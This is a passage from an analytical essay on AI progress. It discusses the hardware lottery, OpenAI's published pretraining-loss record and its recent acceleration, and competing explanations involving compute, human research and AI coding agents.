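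### Chips that favour established methods

More computing power does not help all methods equally. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that research ideas can win because they suit the available chips and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Hooker uses examples from early computer science to argue that this delayed progress by making good ideas look like failures. Trying something different also becomes more expensive as chips become more specialized.

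Chip designers and AI researchers are then like two of Kauffman and Johnsen's coupled species. Suppose the established method does four units of useful work per second on today's chips, and a new method would do two. On chips designed for the new method, the established method would do two and the new method eight. Neither side can gain by moving first, so both stay where they are. Each further improvement to today's chips raises the output of the established combination and increases the loss from moving first, which makes the peak harder to leave.

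The comparison between LSTMs and Transformers gives indirect evidence about how much hardware affects which methods win. Gundlach and colleagues counted arithmetic operations, not seconds, so the Transformer's advantage in their experiments can't come from chips that run it faster. In this one case, the winning architecture seems to have been better as well as suited to the hardware. But hardware may still have influenced which methods researchers spent years refining. Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on how to scale up LSTMs, while researchers spent many years working out how to scale Transformers.

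A neglected method can therefore be at a disadvantage both because it runs slowly and because few people have tuned it. A fair test of Hooker's argument would require giving such a method suitable chips and a comparable amount of tuning. That would be expensive, and few companies would pay for it, for the reasons Hooker gives.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's internal record of how well its models do this. OpenAI tested all of them on the same collection of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure, called log-perplexity or loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model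 gave to each piece of text that actually came next.

According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese news report, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems one after another at about 0.76. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the correct next piece of text.

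In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the calculation.

Loss has fallen faster on a fixed test that is not close to a known ceiling. If AI development as a whole were stuck on a local peak, loss would have stopped falling. OpenAI has reported a decline, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a curve showing that the loss of Anthropic's models has been falling too.

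The earlier part of OpenAI's record suggests that not every plateau is a peak. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The next few models improved greatly, so it would have been a mistake to conclude at the end of 2025 that pretraining could yield no further gains.

OpenAI's models also became more capable during the plateau. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later model that reasons before it answers. Their pretraining loss was about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Developers who had run out of easy improvements in pretraining found more in reinforcement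 learning.

The record has weaknesses as a measurement. Mowshowitz reports concerns that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. He also reports a concern, which he doubts, that the shape of the curve could be an artefact. The test set is small and consists of code, so a developer could lower the loss by training on more code without making the model better at everything else.

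### More compute, better search or human direction

A faster fall in loss could come from larger training runs, better algorithms or better data, and either people or AI agents could have found the improvements. The chart gives only dates and losses, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against compute, which would at least show whether the newer models simply used more of it.

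Some evidence from Anthropic suggests that larger runs are not the whole explanation. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. This figure excludes the experiments needed to find the methods, and OpenAI's models may have used more.

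In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers an explanation that does not require AI to have helped. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept having ideas. Once it solved the problem, two years of human research took effect at once, and it could also use computing power that it previously couldn't. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks that other explanations should have to beat it.

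虎嗅网 reports that one OpenAI researcher credited discussions with Codex, the company's coding agent, for a key insight in the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. Another researcher's idea worked only after Codex suggested changes. The article also cites figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) on tasks that would take a human researcher two to four hours. Agents completed 23 per cent of these tasks without help in March 2026 and 46 per cent in October.

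METR's outside review of Anthropic reached a similarly uncertain conclusion. METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to 虎嗅网, and thought AI assistance was probably an important reason. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

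One of these comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain the first acceleration. The second could have come from the same advance in reinforcement learning, which would have reached Anthropic a year later.

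Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes more of the progress to AI. He estimates that additional research labour, much of it from AI, has about doubled the speed of progress even though computing power has not grown any faster. If so, a shortage of computing power has not yet stopped better searchers from helping. Davidson still thinks a shortage could slow them later, and that methods which work only at larger scales could make the problem worse.

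Companies could separate some of these causes by training four models, one for each combination of old or new methods with the old or new amount of compute. Suppose the old methods give a loss of 0.88 with the old amount of compute and 0.83 with the new amount, while the new methods give 0.80 and 0.74. The extra compute then lowers the loss by 0.05 with the old methods and 0.06 with the new ones. Because the two causes reinforce each other, there is no single correct way to divide the total improvement of 0.14 between them. Dividing the credit for the methods between people and AI would be even harder, since in both examples from the work on Astra a researcher and Codex developed the idea together.
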